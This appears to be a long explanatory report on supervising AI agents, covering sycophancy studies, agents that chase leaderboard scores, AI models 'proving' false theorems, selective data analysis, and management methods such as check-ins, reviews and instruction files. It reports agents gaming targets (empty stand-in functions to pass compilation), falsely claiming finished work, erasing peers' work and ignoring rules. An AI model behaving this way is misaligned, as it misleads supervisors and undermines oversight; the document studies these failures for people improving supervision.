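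The team ran this task again with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, for longer and with no interventions. The agents behaved in much the same way, and the researcher wrote off the whole run. The check-ins then turned up stretches of real work. One agent, which had restarted without its earlier history, began collecting and analysing posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. For a while, others stopped defending their places on the leaderboard and used outside models to test their claims. The restarted agent went back to chasing the score when it lost first place.

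Reruns of the backdoor and blog-post tasks produced similar strategies and failures, and both versions of the blog post used the same main piece of evidence. A supervisor who finds a problem in one run therefore has reason to look for it in the next. But a second run is weak confirmation of the first, because it may share the same mistake.

### Whether supervisors find what they expect

The researcher who thought a run had gone well overlooked the score-chasing, and another who had dismissed a run missed the good work in it. The Arcadia team suspects this happens because researchers ask an AI to search the records for what they already expect to find. The AI will probably find some of it, since a couple of hundred pull requests contain both good and bad work.

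The evidence for this is thin. The account covers five runs, counting the two reruns, and describes a mistaken impression in two of them. Even if the five were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, and the team chose them as illustrations. The team says its researchers often come away with wrong impressions but gives no count.

The two mistakes also have a simpler explanation. The researchers had more material than anyone could read, in language that was hard to follow, and someone who reads only a small part of it will miss things whatever they expect. The researcher who approved the run on invented associations had real evidence in the rising score, and may well have been right about the run as a whole. The rerun of the blog post does not seem to have produced a better post, so it was fair to write it off as a failed attempt, even though it contained work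 worth saving.

In check-ins, the team asks agents directly about competition, and the question may shape the answer, as a reader of the post pointed out. An agent might describe itself as more or less competitive than its behaviour shows, and the team acknowledges that agents can lie in a check-in. The pull requests record what the agents did. A low check-in score is therefore probably most useful for helping the researcher choose which pull requests to read, which is how the team used it.

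Other studies make the idea more plausible, although none was designed to test it. In the experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews redirected the expert programmers' attention, which may be why the extra faults they found were only minor. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had evidence of a fault but misread it, as one would expect of someone who already believes the code is correct.

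Researchers could easily test whether supervisors' expectations affect what they notice. They could take the record of one run, add the same incidents and useful findings to every copy, and give it to several dozen supervisors. They would first tell half the supervisors that the run had gone well and the other half that it had gone badly. If expectations matter, the two groups should find different things in the record. If both groups miss about the same amount, the problem is mostly that there is too much to read, and better summaries would help more than encouraging supervisors to keep an open mind.

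In the meantime, supervisors can borrow from research on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* describes evidence that people rely less blindly on an AI's recommendation if they must make their own decision before seeing it. A supervisor could write down what a bad run would look like, and which submissions would reveal it, before looking at the score or the agents' summary. A second person who has not heard the supervisor's verdict could read a random selection of the submissions. There is little evidence for either step with research agents, but both would take less time than the hundred hours that Kirgis and colleagues spent on their logs.

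It also helps to read what the agents write down for themselves. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes another automated research project, reports four incidents in which agents exploited the scoring. In two of them, the agents had disclosed this in their own reports before the operator noticed anything odd in the scores. This works only while agents record such things and people can understand their notes. Anthropic does not assume that later models will keep recording them.

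## Whether research assistants correct a researcher who is mistaken

Supervisors make mistakes, and a good research assistant points them out. Language models often don't, because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user. Unlike ordinary mistakes, sycophantic ones depend on who is asking. If two researchers hold opposite views about the same data and an assistant tells each of them they are right, it has misled at least one of them, and neither can tell this from their own conversation.

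A research assistant may endorse a wrong hypothesis or build on a flawed premise. It may also try several defensible analyses and report the one that gives the hoped-for result, which can happen without any flattery. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes asking Claude Code whether a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people contained interesting patterns. Claude compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant result, a weak link between more education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019, meaning chance alone would produce a link this strong about 2% of the time). But even nine variables make 36 pairs, and if the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one link that strong about half the time. Claude did mention that it had run every comparison, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem.

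### Why assistants agree too readily

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, so if people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbots learn to agree. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much approval a model loses by being honest. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to flatter the user to different degrees. On a test in which a user kept challenging the model's answers, accuracy was 59.6% without special instructions and 81.9% with the accuracy instructions. About 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions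 or get feedback on emails. Participants found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

The flattering versions did not score higher than the ordinary one. A developer who trained this model on user ratings would gain little by adding flattery but would lose approval by removing the flattery it already had. The tasks were everyday ones, and scientists may be more willing than these users to be told that they are wrong.

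Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes. A model may take a stated hypothesis as a request for support, or prefer text that is consistent with what the user has already written. Some evidence also suggests that a user's opinion can override what the model has learned. Nobody has established how much each cause contributes, so it is hard to know whether better instructions or different training would help more. Training has had limited success so far. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, the agents made less progress on sycophancy than on any other failure.

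### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

An assistant can mislead a researcher without stating anything false, by choosing which evidence to show. Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their guess and how sure they were, and it showed them another sequence. They made three guesses in all.

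| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Many people who try this puzzle guess a rule that is too narrow, such as even numbers that go up by two. A chatbot that fits its examples to that guess might offer 8-10-12, which obeys both the guess and the actual rule, so it cannot reveal the mistake. Users of the ordinary chatbot, which had not been told to do this, became more confident but did no better than users of a chatbot set up to confirm their guesses.

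These people could have gone wrong without being vain or careless. Suppose someone thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely rules, and that one in ten random even sequences goes up by two. If the sequences are random, seeing 8-10-12 should raise the odds of the narrow rule to 10 to 1, and a second such sequence should raise them to 100 to 1. But if the assistant picks sequences to match the person's guess, it would show 8-10-12 under either rule, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that a perfectly rational person who does not know how the assistant chooses its examples grows surer of their guess, while people as a group get no closer to the truth.

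Participants played a five-minute game for $1.10. The difference in success between the chatbots that confirmed guesses and those that contradicted them could be due to chance, and the researchers had not planned the comparison with random numbers. More people dropped out of the random group, though not nearly enough to explain such a large fall in confidence. Unlike the players, a scientist can collect data independently.

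### What an assistant's agreement is worth

How much an endorsement should change a researcher's mind depends on how often the assistant endorses hypotheses that are false. Suppose a researcher is 50% sure of a hypothesis, and the assistant endorses 90% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. If it endorses this one, the researcher's confidence should rise to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 82%

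If the assistant endorses 70% of false hypotheses, its agreement means much less:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 56%

Out of 100 hypotheses, half of them true, the first assistant endorses 55, of which 10 are false, and the second endorses 80, of which 35 are false. A researcher who has the second assistant but assumes it behaves like the first will expect fewer than one in five endorsed hypotheses to be false, when almost half are.

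A second agreement adds little evidence, because a sycophantic assistant that agreed once will probably agree again for the same reason. An objection is still informative. If the second assistant rejects the hypothesis, the researcher's confidence should drop from 50% to 25%.

### Proving false theorems

Researchers can measure how often models endorse false claims in mathematics, where they know which claims are false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 problems from 2025 competitions so that each stated a plausible but false theorem. For example, a question about the difference between the largest and smallest areas of a hexagon became an instruction to show that the difference is 40, which is wrong. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the alterations. The researchers then asked ten models to prove the false theorems. GPT-5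 did best but still produced a "proof" 29% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time.

A model might go along with a researcher's mistake because it wants to oblige or because it can't see the flaw. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for data analysis, between failing to find the truth and letting something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 went along with 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. The 21.5% is better evidence of sycophancy, since the model could evidently do the mathematics. The 47.7% probably includes many cases where the model couldn't see the flaw.

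Two of the same researchers contributed to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which repeats the test with research mathematics. The team took 87 statements from the abstracts of early 2026 papers and altered them to be false. A model passed if it recognised that a statement was false or admitted that it could not prove it. The table compares the pass rates with how often the models answered genuine research questions correctly.

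| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6, which found the rule for Knuth's problem, claimed to prove more than 95% of the false statements. This weakness did no harm on Knuth's problem because it had a solution that a program could check.

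Mathematical ability does not explain these differences well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered research questions about equally well, but GPT-5.4 avoided more than twice as many false proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the research questions and 34 points higher on the false statements. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from training, which developers can change.

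### Analyses that give the hoped-for result

Most research doesn't rest on a proof that could fail, and a researcher has to choose among many reasonable ways to analyse the data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave agents survey data that 73 human teams had already used to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) each did the whole analysis 20 times under each of three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws, and one told it to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

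With the neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. This rose to 5 when the prompt stated a belief, which could easily be chance, and to 18 when the prompt asked for supporting results. The figures for Codex were 3, 4 and 5. The average share of Claude Code's statistical estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the noise. So the prompt changed Claude Code's conclusions much more than its estimates, and a supervisor who read only the written conclusion would have been misled.

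Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing rules. Before running an analysis, an agent can write down what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant. Claude Code wrote such a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt, but in only 8 when the prompt asked for supporting results. However, a rule gave little protection when the agent wrote it after reading an instruction to find support. Their counts imply that at least six of those eight runs reported support, compared with none of the 11 under the neutral prompt.

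This experiment does not quite show an agent failing to correct a mistaken researcher, because the prompt that had a large effect openly asked for selected results, and Claude Code was following that instruction. An honest assistant could have followed it and still made clear that the evidence as a whole was weak. The prompt that stated a belief comes closer to testing ordinary sycophancy, but it attributed the belief to the agent rather than to a supervisor it might try to please. With 20 runs, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect.

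Some of the same researchers also tested whether agents can tell which published findings hold up. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes their benchmark of 221 tasks drawn from 54 papers. A second post, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that replacing a neutral prompt with one that encouraged confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible findings from 62.1% to 74.1%, but cut its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%. Suppose half the findings are reproducible, and Codex approves those at the reported accuracy rates, along with every irreproducible finding it fails to detect. A finding it approves is then 86% likely to be reproducible with the neutral prompt and only 65% likely with the other. So an agent can seem more accurate on reproducible findings while its approval becomes much less informative.

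### The flattering subordinate

Human subordinates also tell the boss what he wants to hear. They usually do this out of fear or ambition, but they often know the truth and will tell a friend, so the boss can learn it from someone who doesn't report to him. An AI agent's training shapes its answers before it works with any particular supervisor, and it may have no separate, candid opinion for anyone to discover.

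In a group of five human assistants, one may be stubborn enough to object to a supervisor's mistake, but five copies of one agent will probably all flatter the supervisor in the same way. However, the supervisor can ask an agent the same question in a new session without giving an opinion, or giving the opposite one. A human assistant would remember the original opinion.

Human analysts also have their own biases. In the immigration study, human teams with anti-immigration views got slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams, although only 2 of 24 teams in each group reported support. Their views may have affected which analyses they chose, even though no one asked them to please a boss.

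### Remedies and whether they work on agents

Researchers can hide their own view, ask for the case against it, consult a fresh agent, or write down the analysis beforehand. The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from chatbots and mathematics problems, not from agents working on a research project.

The number puzzle gives some support for researchers hiding their views from an assistant, since people did best when the examples did not depend on their guess. Hiding a view is harder with an agent that reads the project's notes, draft abstracts and file names, which often reveal what the researcher hopes to find.

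Asking for the case against a hypothesis can at least reduce misplaced confidence, as the contradicting chatbot did. Petrov and colleagues found that telling models to check a theorem before proving it helped, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34 points. But the gains came mainly from models that proved the correct theorem without pointing out the mistake, so the researcher gets a valid proof and may go on believing the false version. Agents may also invent objections because someone asked for them. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) has a useful design for detecting this. It gives a model the same statistical results with different instructions, including to look for every reason to accept the findings and to look for every reason to reject them.

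A fresh agent should help because models are more inclined to accept text presented as their own. When Petrov and colleagues made a false theorem look like the model's own suggestion, the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, describe how this could happen in a long research conversation. A researcher offers a tentative idea, the AI elaborates on it, and the elaboration returns in the next prompt as if it were established. They suggest stopping at important decisions to check the claim against evidence from outside the conversation, but have not yet tested this.

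Running more copies of a model only partly solves the problem. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models each write four answers and pick the best, which lowered the rate of false proofs by 5.4 and 8.6 points. The rate would have fallen further if the models had not often picked a false proof over an honest answer. Having the smaller model repeatedly check and revise a single answer worked better, lowering the rate by 12.5 points.

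Scientists preregister an analysis, writing it down beforehand, so that they can't try twenty methods and report only the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't protect analyses that use language models. A researcher could run an agent many times in an afternoon, find the prompt that gives the desired answer, and then register that prompt as the plan. The paper's remedy is to preregister for the next model, which nobody can have tried yet. The immigration study also suggests a simpler precaution, which is to have the supervisor, or an agent that does not know the hoped-for result, write the rule for what counts as support. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test this, but they could by repeating their experiment with a fixed rule.

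### Newer models and harder questions

Sycophancy has fallen in at least some newer models. GPT-5.4 claimed to prove 62% of false research statements, while GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28%. Codex, running GPT-5.5, also barely changed its conclusions when Alizadeh and colleagues told it to select favourable results. Outside research, Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This suggests that a model with a low average rate can still be sycophantic on particular subjects.

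Other results are less encouraging. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* found that GPT-5.2 was sycophantic on 36% of a set of contradictory mathematics tasks. Claude Code, using a newer Claude model than the one that did so badly on false theorems, did what the prompt asked in 18 of 20 runs. Most models in the *BrokenMath* study were also more sycophantic on problems they could not solve, so progress on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones.

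The best test would use research questions whose answers a few experts know but have not published, as in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations. Each agent would get the same question with no opinion attached, with a researcher's correct opinion, and with a mistaken one. If an agent endorses a false hypothesis 20% of the time with no opinion attached and 50% of the time when a researcher believes it, the 20% reflects its own mistakes and the extra 30 points are sycophancy. Researchers would repeat this on increasingly difficult questions and with each new model. *Beyond Benchmarks* had 87 false hypotheses, but reliably detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would take about 290 per model, unless every model answered the same ones.

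Even on questions that nobody can answer yet, a supervisor can test whether an agent defers to them by presenting a hypothesis as their own view in one session and its opposite in another. Naveed and Fain used a similar test for personal conflicts, counting how often a model sided with both people in the same quarrel. An agent that endorses both hypotheses is agreeing with the supervisor rather than judging the evidence. An agent that gives the same answer both times could still be wrong, but the supervisor would know that their own opinion had not caused it.

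## Which tools of human management work on AI agents

Managers usually deal with flattery, inattention and poor judgement by writing briefs, holding check-ins, setting rules, asking for second opinions, rewarding good work and dismissing people who keep doing bad work. Each of these tools relies on something about employees, such as their memory, their ambition, or their tendency to make different mistakes from one another. AI agents lack some of these qualities, but a supervisor can also do things with an agent that are impossible with a person, such as giving it the same job twice without its remembering the first attempt.

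### Seven stages of supervision

Park and colleagues, who adapted Sheridan's stages to AI coding agents, give the most detailed account of what supervisors do. They watched 19 developers each work with an agent for about 40 minutes on a task from their own project. The developers thought aloud and then drew a diagram of how they supervised. The researchers derived a set of stages from the first eight sessions, then compared it with each of the other eleven and revised it where it did not fit.

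| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest stage in Sheridan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and criteria of success, often over several drafts | Plan, and the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as they appear | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
| Review | Inspects, tests and tries out the finished work | Part of Monitor |
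| Teach | Sends the agent corrections after the review | Teach, after an intervention |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand | Intervene |
| Update Assets (optional) | Records lessons in files that will guide agents on later tasks | Learn |

After Teach, the developer goes back to monitoring or waiting, and after Manual Fix, back to reviewing. A developer who sees a fundamental problem while the agent is working stops the agent and plans again. Planning and teaching became one step because these developers wrote the plan in ordinary language and handed it over, without translating it into commands as Sheridan's supervisor had to. They also wrote down what had happened for the agent, instead of learning by remembering it as Sheridan's supervisor did.

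Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Three demands on developers came up at several stages. Developers had to keep the work in line with what they intended, since agents added work nobody had requested or changed the criteria as they went. Repeated corrections could make this drift worse, because the agent started building on its own earlier assumptions. Developers also had to enforce standards that working code can fail to meet, such as avoiding duplication. And they had to keep understanding code they had not written. One developer sometimes rewrote a risky function by hand to keep a picture of the program in mind.

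Developers had three strategies for managing these demands:

- They put more effort into planning. Some had the agent interview them until it had no more questions, or had two models write rival plans and criticise each other's. They listed what the agent must not touch and gave each small piece of work an explicit end, such as "this test passes and nothing outside file X changes".
- They handed supervision to other agents. One agent might watch for others that had got stuck, or review another's code and send it back until it found no more problems. Some developers used separate reviewers for security, missing tests and needless complexity.
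- They turned repeated guidance into reusable files and programs. One developer kept a file of every mistake the agent made. Another, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program that checked for those faults automatically.

These strategies are what people on Reddit said worked. Park and colleagues did not measure whether the strategies saved time or prevented errors, and they suggest that other researchers do so. They also chose the threads that discussed supervision the most, and 96 of the 102 came from forums devoted to Claude Code or Codex, so the commenters were probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers. The 19 developers heard a description of Sheridan's stages before drawing their diagrams, which may have influenced the drawings.

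### One engineer and 64 agents

A project in May 2026 used all three strategies on a much larger scale. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wrote it in a language called Zig. Zig makes programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in this caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows and up to about 64 copies of Claude at once.

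Sumner began by talking with Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory and recorded this in a second file. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections.

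Running many agents at once caused problems that had not appeared in the trial. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the project began running commands that set aside or erased each other's unsaved work. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later, when he wanted all the code to compile (pass the checks Rust makes before a program can run), agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Some also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later this had stopped.

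Sumner supervised the workflows of his 64 agents rather than each agent individually. He read the workflows' output for problems and changed the process when he found one, much as a senior manager does with departments. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can handle the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a set of principles from Google DeepMind, says this number depends on the task and that sensitive work needs closer oversight at a higher cost.

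This job was unusually easy to check because the new program only had to do what the old one did. Bun's tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they worked on both versions, and on Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. The Rust compiler also produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running before he accepted the result, and he read a lot of the code alongside the original. He could not have read it all carefully, because at an assumed 500 lines an hour, a million new lines would take about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

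Reviewers and tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both recorded a file and checked the result. Rust drops such checks from the finished program, so the recording disappeared too.

The model fees would have been about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, though he adds that Bun would never have spent that time on it. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) checked part of Sumner's account and found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the statement that Claude Code already uses the Rust version.

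### Whether good leaders of people lead agents well

If management tools carry over to AI agents, people who lead other people well should also lead agents well. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested this with 249 people in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. Each person led six randomly assigned teams of people and six teams of GPT-4o agents. The teams, each of three, solved puzzles such as working out why a machine had broken. Every follower held clues that nobody else had and could talk only to the leader, who had to draw out the clues and assign a probability to each possible answer.

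Leaders who did well with people mostly did well with agents too. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement noise. Skill at puzzles could explain some of this, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after adjusting for each leader's score on a solo version of the puzzle, general reasoning and typing speed. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions, had more back-and-forth and said "we" more often, but they did not write more words. A positive tone was about half as strongly linked to success with agents as with people.

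The experiment shows that drawing information out of a team takes much the same skill whether the team is made up of people or AI agents, but this is only a small part of a supervisor's job. The agents only had to hold clues and answer questions. They couldn't falsely claim to have finished a task or cheat to raise a score, so the leaders never had to verify anyone's work. Both tests also used the same kind of puzzle, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Weidmann and colleagues mainly wanted a cheaper way to test leadership, which cost $23 per participant with agents and $114 with people. Some leaders said strong human followers were better to work with because they filtered information and sometimes suggested how to approach the puzzle.

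### Briefs and plans

A brief to a colleague can be short because the colleague fills the gaps from experience and asks when something is unclear. Even between people this can go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", an aviation term for a large difference in rank or experience that hinders communication. The senior person may leave out something important because they assume the junior one already knows it, and the junior one may not dare to ask.

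Agents often guess when a human colleague would ask for clarification. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% because it has changed more than they requested. Instructions for an agent therefore have to state limits that a colleague would take for granted.

Experiments on planning are scarce. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a study in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how well the user and agent did together. One of Park and colleagues' participants said that a plan can't capture all of a developer's intent, and that the gaps appear only at review.

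A research brief probably needs more about the purpose and less about the method. Sumner could specify his method in detail because he was translating a program that already worked. Wen and colleagues' agents, which were looking for something new, did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

### Check-ins

Asking an employee how things are going works only if the employee knows when something is wrong and admits it. Agents do neither reliably. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said their agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. When checking in on an agent, a supervisor should therefore ask for something they can inspect, such as a test result or a file, and not just a report.

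In the survey, 65% of developers wanted agents to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to want pauses where they had already seen agents go wrong. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when an agent used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Placing pauses this way is sensible, but it gives little protection against kinds of failure the supervisor has never seen.

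Agents could decide for themselves when to ask questions. Tomašev and colleagues borrow another idea from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders an employee carries out without thinking about them. They argue that current agents have a very wide one, because they comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule. When agents pass work down a chain, a misunderstanding can travel with it unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge requests that are ambiguous in context, but they do not test a way of doing this. Too many questions would also be a problem, since people already approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests.

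Unlike managers of people, supervisors of agents can also question a copy of an agent without disturbing the original, as Arcadia Impact's team does.

### Standing instructions

Companies give new employees written rules and expect them to remember the rules, know when they apply, and notice when one is out of date. Developers similarly give agents written rules in a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness adds to every session.

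Context files such as AGENTS.md have shown little clear effect on whether agents complete a task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents and found that the files made the work longer and more expensive. Files written by developers helped slightly and files written by models hurt slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led to more testing and exploring. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran 288 trials with Claude and Codex and found no clear effect on correctness, though it could not rule out an effect of up to about 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. Most failures came from badly written code rather than missing information about the project.

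Both studies judged success by tests, but much of what developers put in these files is about conventions and style, which tests rarely measure. METR found that maintainers reject a lot of code that passes its tests, so the files could still be worth having. Other studies disagree with one another, and some found better results or lower costs.

Agents don't always obey the files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes one study in which agents with no reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. In another, agents complied with rules 67.0% of the time when the rules were only in the prompt, and 88.3% when a program outside the model checked compliance. If those rates applied independently to each of five rules, an agent would keep all five about 14% of the time with the prompt alone and 54% with the checks.

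Agents can also be too obedient. In a third study, Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of choices, although the code showed that the file was wrong. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. An experienced employee would usually notice that a handbook was out of date. A supervisor of agents has to keep the instruction file current, or at least say what to do when it conflicts with what the agent finds.

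Some developers on Reddit therefore prefer hooks, small programs that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. A hook runs every time, whereas an agent may give a written rule less weight as its context fills up. When tests used too much memory, Sumner likewise had the operating system enforce limits, writing that he needed stronger isolation than "please". The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, because he had not limited disk use.

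An instruction given partway through a job is weaker still. The agent may keep pursuing its original goal, as happened when Arcadia's researchers asked agents to stop chasing a score. The agents in the shadow evaluations also ignored rules they had acknowledged at the start. Some developers have a tool repeat the goal with every prompt. Others start a new session with better instructions, which is often easier than correcting the agent in the old one.

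### Autonomy in steps

Managers usually give new employees small jobs before larger ones, on the assumption that small jobs reveal the qualities that large ones need. Sumner's three-file trial tested whether one agent could translate a file, but not whether 64 agents could work side by side. A supervisor who wants to run many agents should gradually increase the number of agents as well as the difficulty of the work.

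A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent completes 20 tasks without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 14%, since an agent with that rate would complete 20 tasks without one 5% of the time. After 100 clean tasks, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3%. These limits apply only to tasks of the same kind.

How much autonomy agents get seems to depend a lot on the supervisor's habits. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation and differences between activities about 2%, with the rest unexplained. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards.

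Tomašev and colleagues suggest a better basis for granting autonomy, which is how easily someone can check and undo the result. An agent that drafts an email can have more freedom than one that sends it. Many developers seem to agree. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant more autonomy, over half of the answers called for agents with limited powers, or agents whose actions are easy to observe or reverse. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and agents, adds that moving work back to a person should be routine and carry no stigma, because pressure to be productive tends to push teams only towards more delegation. Taking work back should be easier with agents than with employees, who may take a loss of responsibility badly.

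### Second opinions

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes how code review in human teams catches faults, spreads knowledge, and gives a second engineer the power to stop a change. It works because the reviewer did not write the code and has different blind spots. Sumner reproduced the first condition by giving his reviewers only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and telling them to assume it was wrong. But the writers and reviewers were all copies of Claude, which may explain why most of the faults they missed were of a single kind.

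Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and ran 900 review sessions with three models from two companies. A different model from the one that wrote the work did not review it significantly better than the same model in a new session. But the two found partly different errors. Only 41% of the errors that at least one of them found were found by both.

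Reviews by different models are useful together. Two reviews by the same model found 43% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model found 57%. Part of the gain may come from the outside model being better, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair. A weaker outside model did no better than the first model. Even the mixed pair missed more than two in five errors, so two favourable reviews by agents are weak evidence that work has no errors.

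### Targets and rewards

Under management by objectives, a manager sets a goal and a standard of quality and lets staff choose the method. According to *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), this requires skilled staff, feedback during and after the work, and some freedom to decide. That freedom also motivates people and helps them develop.

Managers use pay and promotion because employees have interests of their own. Economists call the resulting conflict the principal–agent problem, in which the person doing the work may withhold information or put their own goals first. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite laboratory evidence that models can behave as if they had one. More often, agents pursue the stated target too literally. For example, Sumner asked for code that compiled, a target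 that empty functions would meet.

Rewards and threats have little effect on an agent, which has no salary or career, but targets have a very strong effect. An employee who hit a target without doing the work would usually know that the boss would be angry. With an agent, the supervisor has to write the target so that it rules out such shortcuts. Sumner's final target, that every existing test should pass with none skipped or deleted, was much harder to meet by cheating, but few research tasks have a target that good.

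### Track records, hiring and dismissal

A good reputation helps a manager predict how an employee will perform, and it gives the employee something to lose. An agent's record can help only with prediction, and an average can mislead. Suppose an agent succeeds on 190 of 200 tasks, or 95%. If 180 were easy and it failed on 2 of them, it failed on 8 of the 20 hard ones. A supervisor should expect a roughly 60% chance of success on another hard task, and with only 20 examples the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

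*HAIF* proposes that teams keep a register of what they have delegated, how much autonomy each agent had, and how it performed. It also proposes recording how often reviewers accepted work that turned out to be wrong, which matters because a record includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Every copy of a model can share one record, so a team can build it up far faster than a record for one employee, but a new version of the model needs a new record.

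Hiring is easy by comparison, because a supervisor can try several models on an old task whose answer they know and can replace one the same day. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 91% of developers used at least two agents, and 73% matched the model to the task's difficulty. A poor choice can be expensive. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites experiments in which people whose agents ran on weaker models systematically lost money in negotiations with other agents.

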